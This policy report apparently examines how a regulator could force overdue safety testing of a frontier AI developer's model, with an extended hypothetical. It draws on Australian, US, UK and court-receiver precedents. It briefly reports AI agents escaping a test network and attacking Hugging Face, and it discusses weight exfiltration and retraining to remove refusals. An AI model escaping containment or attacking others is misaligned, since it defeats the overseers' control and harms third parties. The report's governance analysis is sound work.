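The two sides disagreed about whether companies felt free to refuse. General Electric's expert found 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients of orders, or 4.6%. The company's supporters took the low figure as a sign of coercion. The judges thought companies might be obeying because the orders were generally sound. The figure is consistent with either explanation, and telling them apart would require a study of the individual orders.

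The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) declined to hear the case, which left the decision standing without endorsing it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that companies now needed expensive litigation to get a neutral hearing. That expense matters less to a frontier developer with billions in revenue than to a small landowner.

The bar can also stop lawsuits by people who think the agency's own work is dangerous. In a case on FindLaw, citizens sued to stop an EPA incinerator. The EPA apparently admitted some problems with its health risk assessment and agreed to keep the incinerator shut while it fixed them. The district court then dismissed the suit because the clean-up was not complete. An AI law with the same bar might prevent a hospital from challenging in court a badly designed filter that a regulator's contractor was adding to the model the hospital used.

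#### What would carry over to AI

General Electric lost mainly because a company could refuse an EPA order without paying anything until a judge had heard its case. An AI law could work the same way. If Tarn refused to admit the testers, the regulator would sue, and Tarn would face penalties only if it had no good reason to refuse. But no testing would happen while the case went on. The EPA can often clean up a site without the polluter's help, but testers cannot do much without access to the model.

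A legislature could instead let officials enter by force or take control of Tarn's systems. That would be faster, but the reasoning in *General Electric* would no longer settle the matter, because the testers might see secrets that Tarn could not make secret again by winning in court. Such a law would need to give Tarn some other chance to be heard, preferably before the testers arrived.

### How long to wait when the model is in use

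A cure period should normally be long enough for a competent team to do the work. For most evaluations, that means at least 20 business days, going by the EU's code of practice. A three-day deadline for a month's work would be a formality, since Tarn could not meet it even if it tried.

On the other hand, Tarn knew about the test long before 1 March. If every missed deadline gave a developer another month, sensible managers would plan on the later date. The regulator could reasonably give less time to a developer that needed a warning for its previous model.

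Two deadlines would work better than one. Tarn might have a week to say whether it disputes the duty and, if not, to send a credible plan for the test. It would have four weeks from the warning to deliver the results. If it missed the first deadline, the regulator could act without waiting for the second.

The regulator could also use the cure period to prepare its own test. Suppose it needs two weeks to hire testers and arrange access, and the test takes four weeks. If it waits until the four-week cure period ends, the results arrive ten weeks after the warning. If it starts hiring on the day of the warning, they arrive after eight weeks, or after six if Tarn misses the one-week deadline. The regulator would sometimes pay to prepare for a test that Tarn then ran itself, but this seems a small expense for a model with several million users.

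Some work can't wait weeks. If attackers are already exploiting a known security flaw in software Tarn uses, and the software's maker has released an update, a day or two may be enough time to install it. If Tarn needs longer because the flaw is in its own software, it could offer to limit the model to vetted customers while it works on a fix. The regulator could then give it more time.

### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

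Judges could review the regulator's plan before the testers arrive or after they have left. Review beforehand can prevent a mistake, and a developer may be less inclined to obstruct testers who have a court's approval, but it causes delay. In the Bavarian beetle case, the owner asked a court to suspend the warning, and the court ruled 44 days after the office had issued it and three weeks after the deadline. Norwich council's challenge over its council houses took nearly ten weeks from the minister's notice to the Court of Appeal's decision. General Electric's challenge to the whole CERCLA scheme took more than a decade.

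American courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply this test to licences for AI models and argue that a developer may be entitled to a hearing before it loses one. They rely partly on a case in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable.

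Mark and Scher also expect courts to let the government act first if a model poses an imminent danger. Courts have let officials seize diseased food before its owner had a full chance to object. A missing test less clearly qualifies as an imminent danger, since the food inspectors knew more about the food than Tarn's regulator knows about the model.

Under the same test, the case for a short hearing is fairly clear when an ordinary evaluation is overdue. Tarn has a strong interest in protecting its secrets, and the regulator may be wrong about whether the November test covered the February version. A judge could decide that point from a few documents, perhaps within a week, while the regulator was still hiring its testers, so the hearing would cause little or no delay. The judge would not need to decide how good the November test was, and an appeal should not stop the work unless a court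 specifically ordered a halt.

Without a strict time limit, though, Tarn's lawyers could turn the short hearing into a long one. A legislature could let the testers begin if the judge had not ruled within, say, ten days. It could also follow the German approach, in which nobody has to approve the work in advance but the firm can ask a court to suspend it. This avoids a hearing when the firm has no real objection.

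Court review after the fact works well for disputes about money, because a court can order a refund, but a court cannot undo a leak. If a risk is so urgent that someone changes Tarn's model without an independent decision first, Tarn should be able to get a hearing within days, while a judge can still stop the work.

### What the developer must be able to contest

Tarn should be able to argue that it never had a duty to test the February version. Under CERCLA, judges decide afresh whether a company is liable. They should do the same here, because the regulator has no special advantage in interpreting a statute.

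Tarn cannot keep raising the point. In *Urteil v. 29.11.2021* (2021), a case about building repairs, Munich's administrative court (VG München) would not reopen the merits of an order that the owner could no longer challenge. It considered only whether the owner had done the work fully and on time. If Tarn let an order to test the February version become final, it could not argue once the testers arrived that the November test was enough. This is fair as long as the order says plainly how and by when Tarn can object.

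Tarn must also have a chance to show that it has complied. It may have sent the results to the wrong office, or finished the test the day before the deadline. This should be quick to settle, and if Tarn is right, the regulator has no reason to send anyone.

Third, a developer could contest whether the chosen work fits the duty. According to a decision on JUSLINE, an older version of Austria's enforcement law allowed a firm to appeal if the enforcement did not match the original ruling. If the regulator had ordered a cyber test but its testers also wanted to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Tarn could object on that ground.

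Tarn might also argue that a milder measure would be enough. Bavarian judges rejected a challenge to the warning in the waste case because the owner had already ignored the threat of a penalty payment, according to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2023). Courts would do better to defer to the regulator on technical choices, such as how many break-in attempts the testers should run, unless the choice was plainly unreasonable. Under CERCLA, judges defer in this way to the agency's choice of clean-up, which they review on the agency's own record.

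Disputes over the cost can usually wait until the work is finished and the amount is known. The Bavarian landowner with the dangerous rocks went to court to stop the authority from collecting the bill. Tarn should not have to pay for testers who sat idle because the regulator forgot to arrange computing power, or for tests the order did not cover. A published list of what a standard cyber evaluation includes would help a judge identify such charges, much as the national contingency plan does for clean-ups. Whether Tarn must put up money in advance is a separate question, which becomes urgent if Tarn is close to insolvency.

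## Working inside a developer's systems

Once the warning has expired and no court has stopped the work, the regulator's testers still have to reach a model that Tarn keeps on its own machines and runs with its own software. A law that gives them "access" without defining it would cause disputes, because the word could mean an ordinary customer account or free use of a data centre. Australia and the United States both let officials work on private computers in some circumstances, and an AI law could borrow several of their rules. But those rules were written for hacked computers, and a frontier model is harder to repair safely.

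### What the work has to reach

| What the regulator reaches | Work that needs it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Query access (sending the model requests) | Most evaluations; checking a filter | The developer supplies a different version from the public one |
| Internal logs | Reconstructing an incident; watching for misuse | Users' private conversations leak |
| Weights | Deeper tests; retraining | Theft |
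| Training code and data | Finding out why a model behaves badly; retraining | Rivals learn the developer's methods |
| Hosting infrastructure | Installing filters, security updates and shutdown controls | The service breaks |
| Staff | Explaining all of the above | Engineers lose time, or are unhelpful |

For the overdue cyber test, the testers could begin by sending requests to Tarn's model with its filters off. They would also want to confirm that they had the right model, which they could do by comparing its fingerprint, a short value computed from the file of weights, with that of the version serving the public. If even one weight is different, the fingerprints will almost certainly be different too. But somebody has to compute the second fingerprint on Tarn's live machines, so even a simple test may need brief access to the hosting infrastructure.

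It helps if the law lists the kinds of access it means, as the EU's procedural rules do. Uuk welcomed the list in the draft rules, partly because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission could ask for.

The law should also distinguish between reading, testing and altering. Reading Tarn's logs doesn't change its systems. Testing uses computing power and may make the model do dangerous things. Altering the model changes what several million people get when they use it.

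Some tests involve altering the model, for example by training it to stop refusing requests. Altering a separate copy that nobody else uses does not affect customers. A sensible law would therefore let testers alter their own copy under their authority to test, but require further authority before anyone altered the public version.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already requires higher-level approval for more intrusive government action. The secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, its most senior official, can send the operator of a critical asset a written notice demanding documents, after considering what it would cost the company to comply. The government pays reasonable compensation for any copies the company must make. In a serious incident, the secretary needs a minister's authorisation to order a company to act. Three ministers must agree before a government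 agency can work on the company's computers.

### Australia's power to intervene

Part 3A of the Act sets out that last power, called an intervention request. According to a Department of Home Affairs chart, officials first try to resolve the incident with the company's voluntary cooperation. If that fails, the secretary applies to the home affairs minister, who must decide personally. The "unwilling or unable" condition applies, and the prime minister and defence minister must agree, but no judge has to approve.

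The minister normally sends the company a draft of the authorisation and gives it 24 hours to comment, but may skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose. In urgent cases, the minister can do all of this orally, as long as he or she makes a written record within 48 hours.

The authorisation must specify what the agency is to do, and the secretary's request to the agency must be identical to it. The agency is the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. Under the Australian Government's text of the Act as of June 2026, a request can cover:

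- gaining access to a computer, modifying it or changing how it functions
- analysing programs and data, and installing a program if the analysis needs one
- copying, altering, restoring or deleting programs and data
- connecting a computer to a network, disconnecting it, or taking it away

A request cannot cover offensive action against whoever caused the incident, or acts that would break certain parts of Australia's telecommunications interception law. The second limit could matter for an AI developer's logs, which contain many of other people's conversations.

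Weights are data, so under this wording the agency could copy, overwrite or delete them. It is less clear that the agency could install a new filter, because the list mentions installing a program only for analysis. The agency might argue that a filter merely alters Tarn's existing software or changes how its computers function. A law written for AI should settle that point. It should also require more authority to delete a model than to copy it, since the only general check in the Australian list is that each act must be necessary and proportionate.

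An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can issue another straight afterwards, but must consider how many there have already been. The minister must also revoke an authorisation that is no longer needed. Tarn's cyber test would probably take about a month, which is longer than one authorisation allows, but 20 days would be ample for installing a security update.

The agency's staff can demand information, help and entry to business premises. If the company keeps them out, they may enter anyway, and a police officer may use reasonable force against property to let them in. The Act does not authorise force against people. The agency must return any computer it took away, and remove any equipment it connected, as soon as practicable once the item is no longer needed or the request ends.

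The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the intelligence agencies, gets a copy of the authorisation within 48 hours. The agency's head must report to the two responsible ministers on what the agency did and how well it worked, within three months after the period set for the work ends. The secretary must also report on the incident to a parliamentary committee.

#### What changed in 2024

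The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), a government handbook, reproduces the earlier text of Part 3A, whose powers could all be used only in response to a cyber security incident. Parliament's amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) included a schedule on managing the consequences of incidents. The current text also lets the government demand information and give orders in other kinds of incident, such as a flood or a physical attack, but the signals agency may still intervene only in a cyber security incident.

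The government seems never to have used the intervention power. Parliament of Australia's *Notifications and other reports provided to the Committee* lists no reports under Part 3A in 2024–25, and any order or intervention would have required one. In December 2025, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* described the powers as "untested". The group, which campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks, wants the government to rehearse using the powers with industry and to publish guidance on when it would use them. Australia is therefore good evidence of how to write such a power, but it does not show whether a signals agency can repair another organisation's computer system in 20 days without breaking it.

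#### Whether the power would reach an AI developer

Tarn's failure to run the test would not be a cyber security incident, so the agency could not step in to run it. Its power to intervene might apply if Tarn's model were breaking into Australian hospitals. Even then, the agency might not be able to work on Tarn's machines as well as the hospitals'.

Global Shield Australia argues that the Act may not cover data centres that train or host frontier models. The Act covers a data centre that mainly serves government or other critical infrastructure and handles "business critical data" for them, whereas an AI developer's data centre mostly serves the developer. But if an incident affects a critical asset, the minister may authorise work on other assets in the listed sectors, which include data storage and processing. The government could argue that Tarn's data centre qualifies on this basis,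 even if it is not itself critical.

*Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) reported that most people Slay consulted thought the Act was not equipped for emerging threats such as AI. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) then proposed a wider definition of "cyber security incident". The new definition would make clear that an intrusion by an AI agent counts, and would also cover an authorised AI system that is "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled" and causes cyber-related harm.

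That definition would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone. The definition would exclude ordinary software bugs and model errors. The proposal was not yet law when the department published it, and the consultation closed on 31 July.

### The FBI and the web shells

In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to plant web shells on thousands of computers. A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. Many owners found and removed the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March, after Microsoft and the government had published tools and advice.

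On 13 April the FBI removed many of them itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* (2021), the FBI copied each shell, then sent a command through that shell telling the server to delete only that file. The operation removed one early hacking group's shells from hundreds of computers in the United States.

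The FBI needed a judge's permission but not the owners'. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston authorised the operation. The government used a search warrant, which it unsealed only when it announced the operation, and the owners got no advance notice, according to Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021). NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) traces the authority to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A 2016 change to that rule made it easier to clean up large numbers of computers that hackers had taken over.

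Nobody had to show that the owners were at fault. The Justice Department said that some owners appeared unable to remove the shells, perhaps because each had its own file name and location, which made it harder to find. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards, by email where it had an address and otherwise through their internet providers.

The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange that had let the hackers in, or look for other malicious software they might have installed. An owner who read the FBI's email and did nothing could soon be hacked again. The FBI has since removed malicious code from private machines in other court-approved operations, including one against a network of hijacked routers (a botnet) in 2024 and one against the PlugX malware in 2025.

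A warrant like this would not get Tarn's test done, because it is for investigating crimes and a late test is normally a regulatory breach. But the Exchange case shows the value of a narrow task. The judge could see exactly what the FBI wanted to delete, and the server's legitimate work did not depend on that file.

### Deleting a file and changing a model

Some work on an AI developer's systems is similarly narrow. A regulator could ask to delete a stolen copy of the weights from a particular server, cancel a leaked password or install a published security update. Each task has a clear end, and another engineer can check it in an afternoon.

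Making Tarn's model refuse to help with break-ins is much harder to do without affecting anything else. Training spreads the model's skill at breaking into networks across billions of weights, and the model probably uses many of the same weights when it helps a company find flaws in its own software. A contractor who retrains the model to refuse break-in requests may also make it worse at defending networks, or at something nobody thought to test. Chen and colleagues checked for only a few such side effects in their retraining experiments.

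A filter is easier to reverse, since Tarn can switch it off, but even a small error rate can block many harmless requests. Suppose 3 million people each send Tarn's model ten requests a day. A filter that blocks one harmless request in 200 would block 150,000 of them every day. Some would come from hospitals and security teams, whose work a cyber filter is especially likely to misclassify as an attack.

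An order to "make the model safer" would therefore leave too much to the contractor. An order to alter a public model should name the change, the test it must pass and the side effects the regulator will accept. A filter, for example, might be required to block 95% of a set of break-in requests and no more than one in 1,000 harmless ones. The contractor could try the filter on 1% of Tarn's traffic for a day or two before extending it. Tarn's old version should stay ready to run so that somebody can restore it within minutes if the new one fails.

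This caution takes time, and in an emergency the regulator may have to accept a crude filter that blocks too much. If hospitals are under attack, that is probably the right choice for a few days, but it would be a poor way to run the service for a year.

### Working on the premises or taking a copy

Tarn would probably prefer the testers to work in its building, where the weights would stay under its control and its engineers would be available. But Tarn could also watch them, delay their requests and give unhelpful answers to their questions. Even METR's investigators, whom OpenAI had invited, could not search its systems directly.

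If the regulator tested a copy of the model in its own data centre, Tarn could not interfere, and the tests could not slow the service for Tarn's customers. But the copy would give thieves a second target. It might also run badly without the software and specialised chips that Tarn uses. If the model then failed to break into a test network, nobody would know whether it lacked the skill or the regulator had set it up wrongly.

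Most tests would be better run on a separate copy of the model inside Tarn's data centre, or that of the cloud company from which it rents machines. The regulator's team would control the machines running the copy, and Tarn's engineers would help set them up and then leave. The regulator should take the model elsewhere only if Tarn obstructed the work or its security was so bad that the weights would be safer there.

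Logs are different. If Tarn might delete them, the regulator should copy the relevant ones on the first day and read them later.

Filters and security updates leave no choice, because somebody has to install them on the machines that serve the public.

#### Keeping the weights safe

A model's weights are easy to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending the file out of the building over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

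The regulator can make stealing the file much harder by limiting the connection's speed. Test results are mostly text, so ten megabits per second may be enough for them. At that speed, a thief would have to send data continuously for more than 18 days, and someone should notice that. The team could also ban portable drives from the room and require two people to approve any copy.

Under the EU rules, a provider may have to switch off its logs of the testers' activity, but Tarn needs such logs to find out whether a tester has stolen something. An independent third party could keep the detailed logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak. Tarn could still measure how much data was leaving the room without seeing what the testers were asking the model.

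Another danger of a cyber test is that the model itself might escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A regulator's test network needs to be sealed at least as well as a developer's, and preferably better than OpenAI's was then.

When the work is over, the team should delete its copies and have someone check that it has done so. The Australian rule on returning equipment is not enough for AI, since it covers computers and devices but does not mention copies of data. The government could return Tarn's server and still have Tarn's weights on its own disk.

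#### Trade secrets

Testers remember what they have seen even after their copies are deleted. An engineer who has spent a month with Tarn's training code may have learned techniques that would save a rival a year of work. The best protection is to show people only what they need for their task. Somebody running a cyber test can usually do without the training code, and somebody installing a security update has no reason to read users' conversations.

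The law can also punish leaks. The Australian Act makes it an offence to record, use or disclose protected information except in listed circumstances. Such a rule should cover contractors as well as civil servants and continue to apply after they change jobs.

But secrecy can go too far. Uuk complained that the draft EU rules protected providers' business secrets but did not require the Commission to publish what its evaluations found. He recommended a public summary that leaves out legitimate trade secrets. In Tarn's case, the public could learn that the model broke into nine out of ten test networks, but not how it got in or how Tarn trained it.

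#### Computing capacity

Suppose the cyber test consists of 5,000 attempts, each lasting two hours. The test will take about three weeks if the testers can run 20 copies of the model at once, and a little over four days if they can run 100.

Unless Tarn has spare chips, running the test faster will slow the service for its customers. The regulator could run the test when demand is lowest, or rent the same kind of machines from a cloud company. It should settle this before the testers arrive, because otherwise Tarn can delay the work by pointing out that all its machines are busy.

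### Published weights and developers abroad

If Tarn has published its model's weights, testing becomes much easier. Anyone can download the model, so the testers don't need Tarn's permission or have to work in its offices. They can run the model without Tarn's filters and train it further, as a criminal could.

Repair becomes almost impossible once people have downloaded the model. A contractor can fix Tarn's own copy and persuade Tarn to publish the new version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it. The FBI could delete the web shells because the hackers had left a way into each machine. A downloaded model normally has no such connection back to its developer, and may be running on a computer with no internet access. Most people who have the model have done nothing wrong, so a court seems unlikely to approve a search of their machines. The regulator could ask hosting platforms to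 stop offering the file, but it would probably do more good by warning the owners of vulnerable networks about what the model can do.

When a developer is foreign, the location of the machines matters. The Exchange operation dealt only with computers in the United States. If Tarn is based abroad but rents servers in the regulator's country, the regulator could test the copy on those servers, provided the law gave it power over the company that runs them. It could also install a filter there, though this would protect only people whose requests went through those servers.

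If every server is abroad, the testers have roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. They can look for dangerous answers, but they cannot switch off Tarn's filters or inspect its weights unless Tarn cooperates. The regulator could make cooperation a condition of doing business in the country, which would work better in a market the size of the EU than in a small one. Otherwise it would have to ask the authorities in Tarn's home country to run the test and share the result. If that country is the United States, current federal law may give those authorities no clear power to run it either.

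## Who carries out the work

Somebody with the right skills has to do the work inside Tarn's systems. The regulator could send its own staff, appoint an outside expert, hire another AI developer, or ask a court to put a manager in charge. For the overdue cyber test, an appointed expert is probably the best choice, provided the regulator employs enough people who can choose the expert and check the work. British financial regulators already appoint experts this way. American judges have gone further and put managers in charge of prison health care and city jails, but that approach has been much slower.

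### The four candidates

The regulator's own staff are the easiest to control, and they don't depend on AI developers for their next contract. They can also start immediately if they are not busy elsewhere. But developers usually pay good testers far more than a government does. A regulator that stepped in only twice a year would have to give its testers other work, such as routine evaluations, to keep them in practice.

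An appointed expert can bring skills that the regulator needs only occasionally. Hiring one takes time, though a list of approved experts and a standard contract would speed it up. The expert may also hope to work for Tarn or its rivals later.

Another frontier developer probably has the most skilled engineers and the most computing power. But it would gain customers if Tarn's model looked dangerous, and its engineers would learn Tarn's methods. Tarn would have good reason to object, and a judge would probably sympathise. The rival could safely help from a distance, for example by lending the regulator its software for running cyber tests.

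A contractor could also give a rival access to Tarn's secrets by accident. METR's investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts at OpenAI. If Tarn's testers did the same with a model that runs on a rival's servers, they would be sending Tarn's secrets to that rival. They would do better to run a model with published weights on machines inside Tarn's data centre.

A court-appointed manager takes over some of the organisation's powers and can then give orders to its staff. Appointing one makes sense only if the organisation is failing at many connected tasks.

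| Who does the work | Competence | Independence | Speed | Regulator's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Depends on pay and practice | High, though they may want to justify the intervention | Immediate, if they are free | Close |
| Appointed expert | High, if the regulator chooses well | Depends on past and hoped-for work | Days or weeks from an approved list | Through the contract |
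| Rival developer | Probably the highest | Poor | Fast, if it agrees | Weak, because the rival may know more than the regulator |
| Court-appointed manager | Good at management; needs technical staff | High, if the court checks for ties | Months or years | Little, because the manager answers to the judge |

### Britain's skilled persons

Britain has two main financial regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. Both can bring in an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person".

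Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act mostly provides for inspection by a hired expert, who writes a report. The regulator can require the firm to obtain the report or can appoint the expert itself. According to the FCA's handbook (2016), the regulator can also use the power on other companies in the firm's group. The FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* explains that the regulator may want information, an assessment, advice or assurance about a firm's regulatory returns.

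Section 166A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* is much closer to a step-in power. It applies if a regulator "considers" that a firm has broken a rule requiring it to collect certain information and keep it up to date. An expert then collects or updates the information. For example, if a bank had let its customer records go out of date, the expert would do the updating that the bank should have done. The regulator does not have to find that the firm refused to do the work.

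The section also deals with some practical problems:

- If the firm appoints the expert, the regulator must nominate or approve that person.
- The expert may demand reasonable help from anyone, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce the demand.
- A duty of confidence does not prevent somebody from handing over relevant information if the regulator approved the request in advance.
- If the regulator appoints the expert, it may make rules that charge its expenses to the firm.

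A similar clause for AI could cover a missing evaluation. Tarn's cloud company could then give the testers Tarn's logs without breaking its contract. The FRONTIER Act's clause on extra assessments lacks this sort of detail.

#### How often the FCA uses experts

The FCA used its section 166 power in 31 cases in 2025/26, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The firm appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA did so in five. In every case, the FCA set the scope and the firm paid. The figures do not show how often the FCA used section 166A, so they are better evidence about hiring experts than about having them do overdue work.

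The FCA completed 19 reviews during the year, which cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million each. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) said that three completed reviews of insurers and insurance intermediaries cost about £625,000 altogether, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. An AI evaluation could cost more or less than this, but a large company can be made to fund serious outside work.

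Letting the firm hire the expert saves the regulator some administrative work, and the firm can often arrange access faster. This would be appropriate if Tarn were only late or had lost its testers, and the regulator could give it a week to choose from an approved list. If Tarn had refused to run the test, the regulator should appoint the expert itself, because Tarn might choose the least demanding one on the list.

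Only 11 expert firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews. Consultants who review a bank may also want the bank as a client, whoever appoints them. The regulator therefore needs staff who can read a reassuring report and tell whether the expert asked the right questions.

### Managers appointed by a court

A receiver is a person a court appoints to take charge of property or an organisation. English courts first used receivers to protect land and rents. From the 1960s, American judges also used them to run schools, and later prisons, whose managers had not obeyed court orders.

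#### Health care in California's prisons

In the 2001 case *Plata*, prisoners sued California over medical care in its prisons. The state agreed to reforms in a 2002 settlement and promised more in 2004, but it failed to carry them out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005) found that poor care was causing a needless death every six to seven days. Four in five senior management posts in the prison health service were vacant. A senior official testified that providing medical care would never be the prison department's business.

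The court considered seven questions before it appointed a receiver. It gave most weight to whether prisoners faced grave harm and whether milder measures had failed or would be futile. It also asked whether further orders would only cause delay, whether the leadership could fix the problem in a reasonable time, whether there was bad faith, whether the state was wasting money, and whether a receiver would probably work fairly quickly.

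The judge appointed a receiver but declined to say that the state had acted out of ill will. State officials did not oppose the appointment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2009) later explained that it had not needed to find the state in contempt (punishable disobedience of a court order) before appointing a receiver.

The judge also explained why hiring someone for a single task would not have been enough. Good doctors would not come to work in the prisons without usable medical records, and the prisons could not create a good records system without competent doctors, so somebody had to fix both at once. An AI developer might have a similar problem if its tests were overdue, its logs were missing and its weights were badly protected. Testers would need the logs, but it might be unsafe to give them access until somebody had fixed the security.

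The same court's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) gave Robert Sillen all of the state prisons chief's powers over medical care, and suspended the chief's own use of them. Sillen could hire and fire staff, buy equipment and renegotiate contracts, including those with unions. He could see any record, enter any prison and interview staff in private. If a state law clearly prevented him from doing his job and he had no adequate alternative, he could ask the judge to waive it.

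The receivership has lasted more than 20 years. The court expected the receiver to return parts of the system gradually, as the state became able to run them. According to *Plata v. Newsom*, a page by the prisoners' lawyers at the Prison Law Office, the receiver had returned medical care to the state at all but three prisons by October 2026, but still had overall authority.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the receiver, because prison doctors also had far fewer patients, which would make better care easier under almost any manager. Other court orders required California to reduce overcrowding, and the number of prisoners fell from about 160,000 in 2006 to about 86,000.

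#### The jails on Rikers Island

New York City agreed in 2015 to reduce violence by staff in its jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. A court-appointed monitor then made more than 700 recommendations. In November 2024, when staff were using force more often than in 2015, the court held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of its orders.

In *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025), Judge Laura Taylor Swain applied the same seven factors as the California court. She also declined to decide whether the city had acted in bad faith. She thought fines would do little, because taxpayers would pay them and the city was already paying large sums to injured prisoners.

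The city wanted Judge Swain to give its own jails commissioner extra powers and protect her from dismissal by the mayor. Swain praised the commissioner but rejected the plan, partly because it did not provide enough independence. Swain decided to appoint an outsider, whom she called a remediation manager, and to leave the commissioner in her job. An AI developer might similarly ask the regulator to put the company's head of safety in charge. That could work if the chief executive had been overruling a good safety team, but not if the safety team was part of the problem.

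The manager may exercise all the commissioner's legal powers to protect prisoners' constitutional rights, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Judge details sweeping powers of receiver set to run Rikers* (2025). The newspaper's *Federal judge appoints former Vermont DOC boss to take over Rikers Island* reported that these include powers over money, contracts and daily operations. The manager has less power over union contracts than some receivers have. Law360 reported that the manager can decide the jail department's position on the contracts' terms but does not have unlimited power to cancel them.

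The jails are meant to comply within seven years. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025) sets out how the city can regain control earlier, one area at a time. The manager's authority over an area ends 60 days after the monitor reports that the city has substantially complied for two reporting periods in a row. The manager can also delegate tasks back to the city sooner. An AI regulator could similarly return a continuing duty, such as protecting the weights, to the developer after two clean security reviews.

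In January 2026 the same court's *Order* (2026) named Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons, as remediation manager. He started in February, more than two years after the prisoners' lawyers and the federal government had asked for a receiver. During his first days, staff left doors unlocked and a housing unit unsupervised, and more than two dozen prisoners fought. By the next day the units were running with no apparent change in practice, according to Kaye in *Remediation manager finds ‘chaotic’ conditions as Rikers reform effort begins*.

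Deml has a team of about a dozen experts. His first plan, published in July, covers staffing, security, discipline, data and leadership, and most of its goals are due by the end of June 2027. It is too early to tell whether the jails will become safer.

#### Whether a court manager would suit an AI developer

A judge using the same seven factors would almost certainly not put a manager in charge of Tarn over one late test. Milder measures would not have failed yet, and nobody would know whether the model was causing grave harm. The case for appointing a manager would be stronger if Tarn had ignored several orders, criminals were using its model to attack hospitals, and its managers could not explain who was responsible for stopping the attacks.

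Even then, finding the right person would be difficult. Deml could move from one prison system to another without working for a competitor. Somebody qualified to run a frontier developer has probably worked for one, and may still own shares in it. The judge would then have to make the manager sell them, which could be expensive if the company was about to go public.

The process would also be too slow for most AI risks. California's receiver started more than nine months after the judge decided to appoint one, and New York's about nine months after the equivalent decision. A judge can move faster in an emergency, but stopping the model for a few weeks would usually be simpler than finding a new manager for the company.

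### Whether AI regulators have enough people and computers

Suppose a regulator supervises six developers that each release four models a year, and a quarter of the required tests are late enough to need outside help, which makes six interventions a year. If each needs five people for two months, the work fills five full-time jobs. But if two tests are overdue at the same time, the regulator needs ten people. It could employ five and draw the other five from a list of approved experts.

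Demand for computing power also comes in peaks. The cyber test of 5,000 two-hour attempts would take 10,000 hours of running time. If each copy of Tarn's model occupied eight chips, and each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the bill would be $240,000. A regulator could probably afford that, but to finish in a little over four days it would need 800 chips at once. It would have to reserve them in advance, preferably from a cloud company that had not invested in Tarn or a rival.

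The main public bodies that could do this work have different weaknesses. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model and appoint experts, but it needs people who can supervise those experts. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several frontier models, but it relies on developers' cooperation and sometimes gets only a few days for testing. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, but it cannot intervene if a developer refuses. It also recently lost two prominent staff members, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

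#### The office in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in one line of its definitions, and does not mention CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up confidential channels for incident reports and to write rules on risk frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and verifiers' conflicts of interest. The office would then have to license the verifiers and read what they and the developers submitted. But the bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire technical experts, and allows it to charge only limited fees.

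An earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale. At $1.30 to the pound, each year's money would cover about 30 reviews at the FCA's average cost, if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending law, and it could fund the new office the same way. But the new office has to recruit its first employees while writing all its rules in six months, so it is unlikely to have a team ready to test Tarn's model.

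Adding a step-in power to the bill without providing the staff to use it could do harm. Developers would soon notice if the regulator never used the power. The regulator might instead hire whoever was available, and declaring Tarn's model safe after a poor test could be worse than not testing it, because Tarn's customers might rely on the result.

### Keeping appointed experts independent

Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or would like to. A strict rule against ties to the industry would therefore exclude many of the best testers, while a loose rule could let Tarn's former or future employees decide whether its model is dangerous.

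The EU's rules require the Commission to consider an expert's ties to AI providers, including recent contracts. Uuk argued that the draft rules were too weak because they concentrated on formal links, could miss research grants, advisory board seats and free computing power, and did not require experts to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and it publishes its experts' declarations.

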